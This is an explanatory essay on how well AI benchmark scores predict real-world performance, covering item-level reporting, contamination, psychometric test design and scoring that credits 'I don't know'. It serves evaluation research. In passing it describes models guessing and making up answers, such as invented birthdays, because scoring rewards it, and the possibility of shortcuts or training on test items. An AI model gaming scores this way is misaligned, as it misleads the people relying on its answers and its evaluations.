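C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the equation predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

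Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. They assumed for simplicity that capability is a single number and found that the assumption worked well, but they didn't prove it.

Their capability number also closely tracked how long a task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. It explained 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. These tasks are closer to work than an exam is, but they are also a benchmark, so on the whole the evidence shows that scores on some tests predict scores on others.

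It is unclear why one number predicts performance so well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. There may be one deep ability that improves a model at everything, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. If the first is true, a high exam score suggests that a model will also do well at work nobody has tested, but if the second is true, it suggests this only for the things developers have worked on.

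Epoch AI found a hint of the second. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in the data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at carrying out long computer tasks as agents but weaker at vision and advanced math. This suggested that Anthropic had worked hard on coding and that the benefits hadn't spread to everything else. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and the weakness in math didn't last. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an important open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

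A strong correlation across all models can also be nearly useless to a buyer. Epoch AI's comparisons include some very old models, and almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below a model from 2025. Someone choosing a model today is comparing a few good ones with similar scores. Statisticians call this range restriction and estimate its effect with a standard formula:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

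Here r is the correlation across all models, r′ is the correlation among the models being compared, and u is the spread of exam scores among those models divided by the spread among all models. If exam scores and performance at work have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, but exam scores on the buyer's shortlist have only 30% of the full spread, the correlation within the shortlist drops to 0.37.

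Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging AI agents by predictive validity. An evaluator would rank several versions of a system on known tasks, rank them again on new ones, and measure how well the rankings agree. Patel argues that rankings based on average scores often don't hold in new settings. Evaluators could test an exam the same way, by comparing how systems rank on the exam with how they rank on tasks from the job.

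### When a score carries over

An exam score is most likely to predict performance at work when the job resembles the exam, meaning that the model receives all the facts in writing, its answer is the finished product, and someone can check the answer before anyone relies on it. Proving a theorem meets these conditions almost perfectly, and giving a second opinion on a hospital record meets most of them. Advising a worried person at home doesn't, because that person may leave out the crucial symptom and has no way to check the reply.

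Tasks therefore matter more than professions. A hospital might reasonably trust a model to suggest diagnoses to a doctor but not to talk to patients unsupervised. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 cases in education, health care and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often weren't reliably useful. Those cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that medicine and law aren't unusual.

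Low scores are usually more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer a written question about pneumonia, with every symptom listed, is unlikely to advise a real patient well, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee good advice. An employer can therefore use an exam to rule out weak general-purpose models before testing the rest on the job. Exams are a poor way to judge specialized tools, because a program that only searches a database of court decisions would fail the bar exam even though it would never invent a case.

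## Secret exams and publishing results question by question

An employer who uses an exam to rule out weak models can learn more from the wrong answers than from the total score. A model that misses 20 assorted medical questions poses a different risk from one that misses all 20 questions on drug doses, even though both get the same score. For some exams, researchers can't publish the wrong answers because they had to promise the exam's owner to keep the questions secret.

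The SAT was one of these secret exams in 2014. Davis said AI researchers should "under no circumstances" use such a test if they first had to sign a strict non-disclosure agreement. The test maker's name would add some authority to their results, but Davis thought they would lose far more by being unable to discuss how a program behaved on specific examples.

Davis's criticism of exams depended on the freedom to print their questions. One question in the Kaplan practice test is about an electroscope, an instrument with a metal knob and thin metal leaves that spread apart when they carry a charge. A positively charged rod is brought near the knob, and the student has to choose the true statement. The intended answer is that a grounding wire is enough to give the instrument a negative charge. But the leaves would then be negative too, and "the leaves are negatively charged" is another option.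 Readers can judge for themselves whether Davis was right. Davis allowed that the real SAT may have been more carefully checked, but had no way to find out.

### What exam owners protect

Exam owners have good reasons to keep questions secret. If an SAT question leaks, students who have seen it gain an advantage, and the difficulty that College Board measured in trials is no longer accurate.

College Board's *SAT Testing Rules* (2026), last revised on September 29, are a contract with each student. Students may not copy questions, memorize them to write down later, or discuss them with others. College Board can cancel the scores of anyone who breaks these rules and ban them from its future tests. It owns the questions and the answers that students submit.

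This contract is with students, not AI researchers, but it leaves researchers no legitimate way to enter a model in the live exam. Students have to use College Board's own app, close every other program and stay away from AI tools. Practice tests are much easier to get, but College Board does not give anyone permission to use its copyrighted content, including practice questions, with generative AI. Copyright law may allow some research without permission, though a cautious university might not want to test that in court.

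The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) sells licenses to companies that prepare students for the bar exam. *2026 NextGen UBE Study Aid and Sourcebook Licensing Information* (2026) covers only questions that NCBE has already made public. A license costs at least $2,500 to start, plus $15 or $20 per participant for most sets of practice material. Companies that put the questions online must protect them with passwords and firewalls, and need explicit permission to use AI tools to "enhance or manipulate" the material. It is unclear whether asking a model to answer a question would count.

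NCBE's *Website Terms of Use* (2022) also require visitors to get permission before reproducing or sharing exams and sample questions from its site. A researcher could therefore report a model's score on these questions but might have to leave out the text of the ones it missed.

The US medical licensing exam is also secret. Early studies that claimed a model had passed it used sample questions or other sets of medical questions. NBME, one of the exam's owners, considers proposals from outside researchers who want to use its data. They have to submit a detailed study design, and NBME staff decide whether the project fits its policies. This gives some researchers access, but it also lets an exam's owner choose which studies go ahead.

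Davis's rule looks a little too strict today. In 2014, few AI programs were trained on huge collections of web pages, so researchers had less to gain from keeping an exam secret. Now a secret exam is one of the few that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. But if nobody may discuss the questions, readers have to trust that the questions were sound, the marking was correct and the model didn't find a shortcut.

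### What an average can hide

Even when nothing is secret, researchers often publish only a single score for the whole test. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that this makes it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of the results showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

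An average can hide a group's high error rate if that group is a small part of the test. Suppose darker-skinned women appear in 20% of the photos, and the system gets 34.5% of those photos and 3.9% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 34.5% + 0.8 × 3.9%, or about 10%. That rate would fall to 3.9% if the test had no darker-skinned women and rise to 19.2% if they appeared in half the photos.

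Burnell and colleagues give four guidelines for avoiding this problem:

- Break down results by any features of the items that might affect performance, and explain how you calculated the averages.
- Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
- Publish every recorded result for each system on each item.
- Publish information about each item, including the correct answer and the labels.

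Question-by-question results can also show where a system and a person would make up for each other's mistakes. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system, when using both would have been better.

Labeling items takes a lot of work. Also, the more ways researchers divide the results, the more likely they are to find a difference that is due to chance. If they make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

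Publishing the raw results takes fewer resources, but it was rare. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers from leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Researchers got little credit for the extra work, and many feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish further discoveries first.

### How to find a bad question

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* made the case for releasing item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should be the default and presents OpenEval, a public collection built to show that this is feasible. OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record can hold the original question, the exact prompt the model received, the model's settings, its answer and the mark. The prompt is worth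 keeping because changing it can change a score by several points, as Martínez found with GPT-4 on the bar exam.

Evaluators can use these records to calculate each question's discrimination, as exam writers do. Suppose five models take a ten-question test. The table shows each model's marks on two of the questions and, for each of those two, how many of the other nine the model answered correctly.

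| Model | Question 1 | Score on the other nine | Question 2 | Score on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The discrimination of an item is the correlation between the two columns:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here x is a model's mark on the question, s is its score on the other questions, and x̄ and s̄ are the averages over all five models. If s included the question itself, the question would be partly correlated with itself. For question 1, x̄ is 0.6 and s̄ is 5, so the numerator is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 + (−0.6) × (−2) + (−0.6) × (−3) = 5. The two sums in the denominator are 1.2 and 26, which gives r = 5 / √31.2 ≈ 0.90. The same calculation for question 2 gives −5 / √55.2 ≈ −0.67.

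Model A, the strongest, missed question 2, while the two weakest models got it right. Pass rates alone don't show this, because three of the five models got each question right. The answer key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the question may test something different from the rest. The correlation only helps the evaluator find the question, and someone then has to read it to find the cause. With five models, the pattern could also easily be chance.

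The OpenEval researchers did this for 567 MMLU items, using 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, using 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro was intended as an improvement on MMLU, with more wrong options, more careful question selection and expert review.

One MMLU item had a discrimination of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. Two others had negative or near-zero values, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, which suggests its makers' work improved the test, but some items were poor despite the expert review.

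Many MMLU-Pro items were also very easy for the newer models. An easy item can have low discrimination without being faulty, so the researchers compared similarly difficult items. MMLU-Pro still did better at most difficulty levels. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because different models took the two tests. Models also often share training data or descend from one another, so 72 models provide less evidence than 72 unrelated test takers would.

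The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of related MMLU-Pro items. The four main groups seemed to differ by the kind of thinking they required, such as calculating in several steps or recalling specialist facts, rather than by subject, so two physics questions could belong to different groups. The descriptions of these groups are tentative, because GPT-5 suggested them and the researchers then revised them. If they are right, a company that breaks down its MMLU-Pro score by subject could miss the differences that matter most.

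### A logic test that depended on the answer

Factor analysis revealed a stranger pattern in Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests. The task is meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states, among other facts, that wolves are afraid of mice, sheep are afraid of mice, and Emily is a wolf, and then asks what Emily is afraid of. The answer is "mouse".

If the task measured only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal is the answer. But when the OpenEval researchers sorted the items into three groups by how models performed on them, the groups closely matched the answers:

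| Group of items | Answer is "wolf" | Answer is "cat" | Answer is "mouse" | Answer is "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

Some models probably favored certain animals. For example, a model might tend to answer "wolf" because characters in stories are often afraid of wolves. If it always answered "wolf", it would get about a third of these items right without any deduction. Its total score would look like that of a model that reasons correctly about a third of the time.

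Part of the difference between the models' scores came from a preference for particular answers, which nobody could have seen in the totals. Some of the models may still have been able to reason, since the analysis explains differences between models, and a model that always reasoned correctly would get every item right whatever the animal.

### Solving half the question

Evaluators can sometimes detect a shortcut in a test by removing part of each question and checking whether a program can still answer it. The best-known case is SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for which a program has to decide whether the second sentence must be true given the first, must be false, or could be either.

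Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the second sentences alone. It scored 67.0%, when it should have done little better than the 34.3% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

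The clues came from the way people had written the sentences. Paid workers saw a first sentence, such as one about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, and had to write three more to go with it. They worked quickly and fell into habits:

| Relation to the first sentence | A worker's sentence | Common habit |
|---|---|---|
| Must be true | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
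| Could be either | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a reason |
| Must be false | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negative word |

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example included a true sentence about "animals outdoors" and an uncertain one in which puppies run "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" later turned out to be among the words most typical of sentences that had to be true. Length was also a clue, since about half of the sentences with 12 or more words could be either true or false.

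Davis explains why the usual tests didn't catch this. Researchers generally split one collection at random, training a program on one part and testing it on the other. The workers' habits appear in both parts, so a program that has learned them does well on the test but fails on sentences from elsewhere.

Gururangan and colleagues then gave the full pairs to three of the strongest programs of the time. The best one scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the pairs that the one-sentence program had answered correctly, and 72.7% on the rest. The shortcuts had clearly raised its score, but it had learned more than shortcuts, since it was usually right even where the clues had led the one-sentence program to the wrong answer.

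Later researchers tried to build a collection without such clues. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), programs that saw only one of the two sentences in each question did poorly. But a low score on half the question doesn't prove that the whole question is a good test. On the second of the collection's three parts, a program that saw both sentences got 43.3%, and one that saw only the second sentence got 42.6%. The questions were so hard for programs at the time that seeing the whole question barely helped.

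The same check works on exams. The AI system that answered four South Korean literature questions without seeing the passages had, in effect, undergone this check. But researchers need the questions to run it, so an evaluator who publishes only a score, or even a full list of right and wrong answers, doesn't give them enough.

### Publishing questions without training the next model on them

Published questions can end up in training data and raise the scores of later models, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can also help prevent this. Developers can't remove test questions from their training data without knowing what they are, and outsiders need question-by-question results to investigate a suspicious score.

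This is only half convincing. It assumes that developers want to remove the questions, and even those who do will miss many reworded copies, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with programming problems. Evaluators therefore need some control over who sees a test and when. They have several options, which they can combine:

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Only the evaluators | Outsiders can't check the questions |
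| Staged release | Everyone, but only after a set date | Evaluators have to keep writing new questions |
| Verified access | Researchers who register and accept the terms | A single recipient can leak the questions |
| Public sample | Everyone sees some of the questions | The sample may not be typical of the rest |

Staged release comes closest to satisfying both Davis and those who worry about contamination. The questions stay secret while models take the test, and anyone can examine them afterward. Entrance exams in countries that publish each year's paper already work this way. The benchmark's makers should announce the release date in advance. Otherwise, they could keep delaying the release if the results were embarrassing.

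Verified access can be much like the agreements Davis warned about. It makes sense to forbid researchers to post the whole test online, but if they can't print even one faulty question, they still can't show readers what is wrong with it. A fairer agreement would let them quote a few questions, which the benchmark's makers could then retire and replace.

A held-out test is also not fully secret, because evaluators usually have to send the questions to a company's computers to test its model. A contract can require the company not to keep the questions or use them for training, but the evaluators have to trust the company to comply.

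Comparing scores on public and held-out questions can reveal contamination if the two sets are equally hard, but only if the held-out set is large enough. Suppose a model gets 90% of 250 public questions right and 80% of 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 250 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.06

The margin of error is about twice that, or 12 points, so a gap of ten points could be due to chance. With 500 held-out questions, the margin would be about five points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

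### Who could see FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath shows why evaluators should also state exactly who has seen a private test. Epoch AI introduced this benchmark of several hundred original, very difficult math problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them secret to prevent contamination. The leading models of the time solved less than 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

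Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, after critics raised the issue online, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that the organization should have been more open with them. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

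Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that doesn't prove cheating. OpenAI had used a different version in December, probably with more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems.

The critics still had a good point. A held-out test is supposed to be hidden from the companies whose models take it, but OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, could see most of this one, while outsiders who wanted to check the result could not. Keeping the partnership secret as well had nothing to do with preventing contamination. Epoch AI later withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. This was an improvement, but by the calculation above, a set that small can reveal only a large difference.

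### Reporting in 2026

The AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes from several countries, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain a test's purpose and method, the model's settings and the limits of the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, which would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath.

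The institutes want almost every score to come with a confidence interval. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

They also say evaluators should withhold dangerous information (such as how to make weapons), methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and enough of the test to prevent contamination. How much of the test to withhold is an open question, but they think it has to be a large proportion, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. They suggest that impartial outside bodies, including the institutes, should keep the withheld questions. More sensitive details can go to governments and other trusted groups, or to the developer that has to fix a problem.

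This advice is sensible but less demanding than the guidelines by Burnell and colleagues. The institutes ask for enough detail to interpret a score and, where feasible, to repeat the test, but they don't specifically ask evaluators to publish the result for every question.

Shared formats make that easier. Every Eval Ever, a format and public collection run by volunteers, stores both total scores and results for individual questions, and can convert the output of several popular testing programs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined Every Eval Ever's data with descriptions of benchmarks and models to study how well people report their tests, examining more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

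For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the published results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. For tests of AI agents, details of the plan and the limits on the agent were always missing.

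Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 cases in which a model's developer and an outside group had both reported a result on the same benchmark. On average, the outside groups reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported 0.0%. The true figures could be higher, because the collection may have missed details in companies' longer documents. But no one could have repeated the developers' tests from the collected results alone.

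For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers can seldom check a score against someone else's. Where several organizations used the same scoring method, their results differed by more than five percentage points in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but so much information is missing that it is often impossible to tell.

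Leading developers still mostly publish total scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exams in 2023. Among academic groups, HELM, a project that runs many models through the same benchmarks, releases results for each question, and Desai and colleagues did the same for their 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Developers could do this for any test they are free to share. They would not need to rerun the test, because they already have every answer when they calculate the score. They would mainly have to convert, check and upload the files.

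## Building tests for AI systems

Researchers can use published results to find a benchmark's bad questions after its release, but its makers could avoid many of those questions by building the test the way psychologists build theirs. Sühr and colleagues describe the usual steps: decide what to measure, write items that should reflect it, try them on a sample of the people the test is for, and revise until the answers come out as expected. They want AI researchers to follow the same steps with models.

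Most benchmark makers skip some of this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used statistics to compare models. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

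### Defining the construct and writing the items

Bean and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of what the test measures and what it leaves out. "Reasoning" is too vague, because two people could write quite different tests of it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can detect when a question lacks a necessary fact. Exams rarely test this, because examiners try to supply everything a student needs. But the ability matters in practice. In the British study of medical advice, for example, users often left out important symptoms. The evaluator might define the ability as solving a short arithmetic problem when it contains enough information, and otherwise identifying what is missing. This definition leaves out related skills, such as recognizing that a stated fact is false.

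The items should depend on this ability and as little else as possible. One way to achieve that is to write them in sets that vary one feature at a time:

| | All facts given | One fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy numbers | A 60-liter tank fills at 12 liters a minute. How long does it take? | A 60-liter tank fills at a steady rate. How long does it take? |
| Awkward numbers | A 61.3-liter tank fills at 11.7 liters a minute. How long does it take? | A 61.3-liter tank fills at a steady rate. How long does it take? |

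If a model solves the top left item but not the bottom left one, it has trouble with arithmetic. If it solves both items on the left but invents a filling rate for the items on the right, it has the problem the evaluator is looking for.

The sets also allow stricter scoring. A model that always calculates an answer gets half of these items right, and so does one that always reports missing information. If the evaluator gives a point only when a model gets both items in a pair right, both models score zero.

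The evaluator then needs many such sets, worded in different ways and about trains and recipes as well as tanks. Questions copied from an exam may not be varied enough. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger ones.

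### Trying the items on models

Next, the evaluator gives the items to many models, calculates each item's difficulty and discrimination, and corrects or drops the bad ones. The evaluator can also look for shortcuts by removing part of each question and checking whether models can still answer it, as researchers did with SNLI's sentence pairs. Some items will look good by luck, so Sühr and colleagues recommend checking the selection on answers that weren't used to make it.

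Someone who only wants to rank models can drop an item that every model gets right, as an exam writer would. But a hospital that wants to be sure a model never makes a certain basic mistake should keep the item, because the next model might fail it.

Difficulty and discrimination also depend on which models take the test. Psychologists calibrate a test for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, but nobody has settled what the corresponding population of models is. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from the same few originals. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, and 60 of them are versions of one original. Those 60 all fail an item that the other 40 get right. The item's difficulty, measured as the share of models that get it right, is 0.40, so it looks hard. If the 60 versions count as a single model, the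 difficulty is 40/41, or 0.98, and the item looks very easy.

Researchers disagree about whether a model is like one person or a whole population. Some treat each model as an individual, while others compare the spread of one model's answers with the spread among people. Models improve so fast that any sample is soon out of date. Sühr and colleagues leave these questions open and suggest that the field may need methods that don't require a fixed population. Until then, evaluators can at least report which models they used and check whether the results change when they count each model family once.

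AI researchers have one big advantage over psychologists because they can experiment on the test taker. They can ask a model the same question again with the options reordered, or give two models the same extra training so that neither has had more practice.

The last step is to check that the scores predict something outside the test. For the test of missing facts, the evaluator could have people bring real problems to ten models and count how often each model asks for a detail it needs. If the models that score well don't ask more often, the test isn't much use. With only ten models, the correlation would have to be about 0.63 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

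### Choosing questions to suit the model

Once a test has many items with known difficulties, a model doesn't have to answer all of them. Item response theory shows which ones are worth asking. Its simplest version has one parameter for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the SAT's formula with no guessing and the same discrimination for every item, so the probability of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. A model with θ = 1 answers an item with b = 2 correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. The probability is 50% when b = 1 and about 88% when b = −1.

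An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a model gets an item of difficulty b = 0 right and one of difficulty b = 1 wrong. The best estimate of its ability is the θ at which its probabilities of getting each item right add up to 1, the number it got right. That θ is 0.5, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model gets that item right, the estimate rises to about 1.2 and the next item should be harder. The test stops when the estimate is precise enough.

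Items close to the model's level are the most useful because their results are the hardest to predict. If the model has probability P of answering an item correctly, that item adds P(1 − P) to the precision of the ability estimate. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 40 items that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error is 1 / √(40 × 0.25), or about 0.32. If the model had a 98% chance on each item, the evaluator would need more than 500 items to be equally precise.

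Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that AI benchmarks should be adaptive. An adaptive test costs less to run, and evaluators can give less weight to poor questions. The test also reveals fewer questions to the company whose model takes it, which helps keep the rest secret.

Adaptive testing assumes that a model good enough for hard questions will almost certainly get easy ones right. That is a fair assumption about people but not about models, as GPT-5.2's answer to the car wash question showed. An adaptive test would quickly move such a model on to harder questions and might never find the mistake, leaving the same gap that Davis found in human exams. Evaluators could fill that gap by also giving every model a fixed set of easy questions.

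The evaluator also estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of particular models, so the scale can change if the evaluator recalibrates the test a year later with newer models.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by rating the questions themselves. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual and how time-consuming a question is. Guidelines describe each level from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

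The researchers had GPT-4o apply the guidelines to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings closely matched the levels that five people had agreed on together. They then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale.

In the study's preprint (2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its average score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3, because the share of right answers at each difficulty level would have stayed the same.

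The ratings can also explain why one model gets very different scores on tests that supposedly measure the same skill. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which typically demand levels 2 and 1, respectively. It got 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard's olympiad problems, which have demands of around 4 or 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the model reasons about mathematics very well or hardly at all.

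To test whether the ratings can predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model. The program used a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. On average, it gave a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new kinds of tasks and 75% for benchmarks the program had never seen. Guessing would give 50%.

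A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. Training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds for the simple program.

These results are good but easy to overstate. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions. The questions also ranged from simple date arithmetic to olympiad problems, and it is easier to rank such different questions than to predict results on similar ones.

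The ADeLe Team also applied the method to human exams, and puts the construct validity of the SAT and the law school admission test, as AI benchmarks, at 0%. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on the scale for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1. The SAT questions, which supposedly test critical thinking, met both conditions only on the scale for how unusual a question is.

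This rule is too strict to support a figure of 0%. An exam whose questions all required level 3 logical reasoning would fail the rule because the levels wouldn't vary. It would be bad at measuring exactly how well a model reasons, but a model would still have to reason to pass it.

ADeLe's first version covers only text and has few questions at the highest levels, which is a serious limitation now that models are much stronger than those in the study. It also relies on people's idea of what makes a question difficult. The car wash question would probably get low ratings on most scales, so the method would wrongly predict that a strong model answers it correctly. Evaluators can therefore use the ratings to help choose questions, but they still need to test the model.

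### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an answer of "I don't know". Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

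The paper argues that this kind of scoring is one reason models make things up. In one example, a DeepSeek model gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. Pre-training is part of the cause, because birthdays follow no pattern and a model that has seen a date once or never can't work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has only been pre-trained to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

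Developers could correct this later by training the model to admit uncertainty. But those who want higher benchmark scores have a reason not to, because a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says when it isn't sure.

The solution Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and tell the model about it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

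p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should say it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.)

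The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |
| Guessing model | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | −32 |

Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. In this formula, that penalty corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly among five options, so it only canceled out the expected gain from blind guessing. A law firm that wants no invented cases would need a much higher threshold.

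Some evidence suggests that models can follow such a rule, though not exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, declined to answer more often when its confidence was lower or the stated threshold was higher. But it gave its confidence too little weight. When the threshold rose by one percentage point, its confidence had to rise by about 1.5 points for it to remain as likely to answer.

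The proposal wouldn't remove every incentive to build models that guess. Companies also want their models to seem helpful, and customers may dislike one that often answers "I don't know." The adjusted score also combines a model's ability to answer correctly with its ability to recognize when it can't, so evaluators should still publish the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers. But changing the scoring takes little work, and evaluators can do it with questions they already have.

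### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known attempt to write a harder exam for AI is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected difficult questions from experts in many fields and published 2,500 of them. When the exam came out, the best model scored about 8% on the full set.

That score was low partly by design. The organizers tested submissions on leading models and discarded any question requiring an exact written answer if a model got it right. Scores then rose quickly. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 40%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

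Many of the questions were faulty. Reviewers spent three to five minutes on each one, and their instructions allowed them to skip checking an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. An analysis for FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

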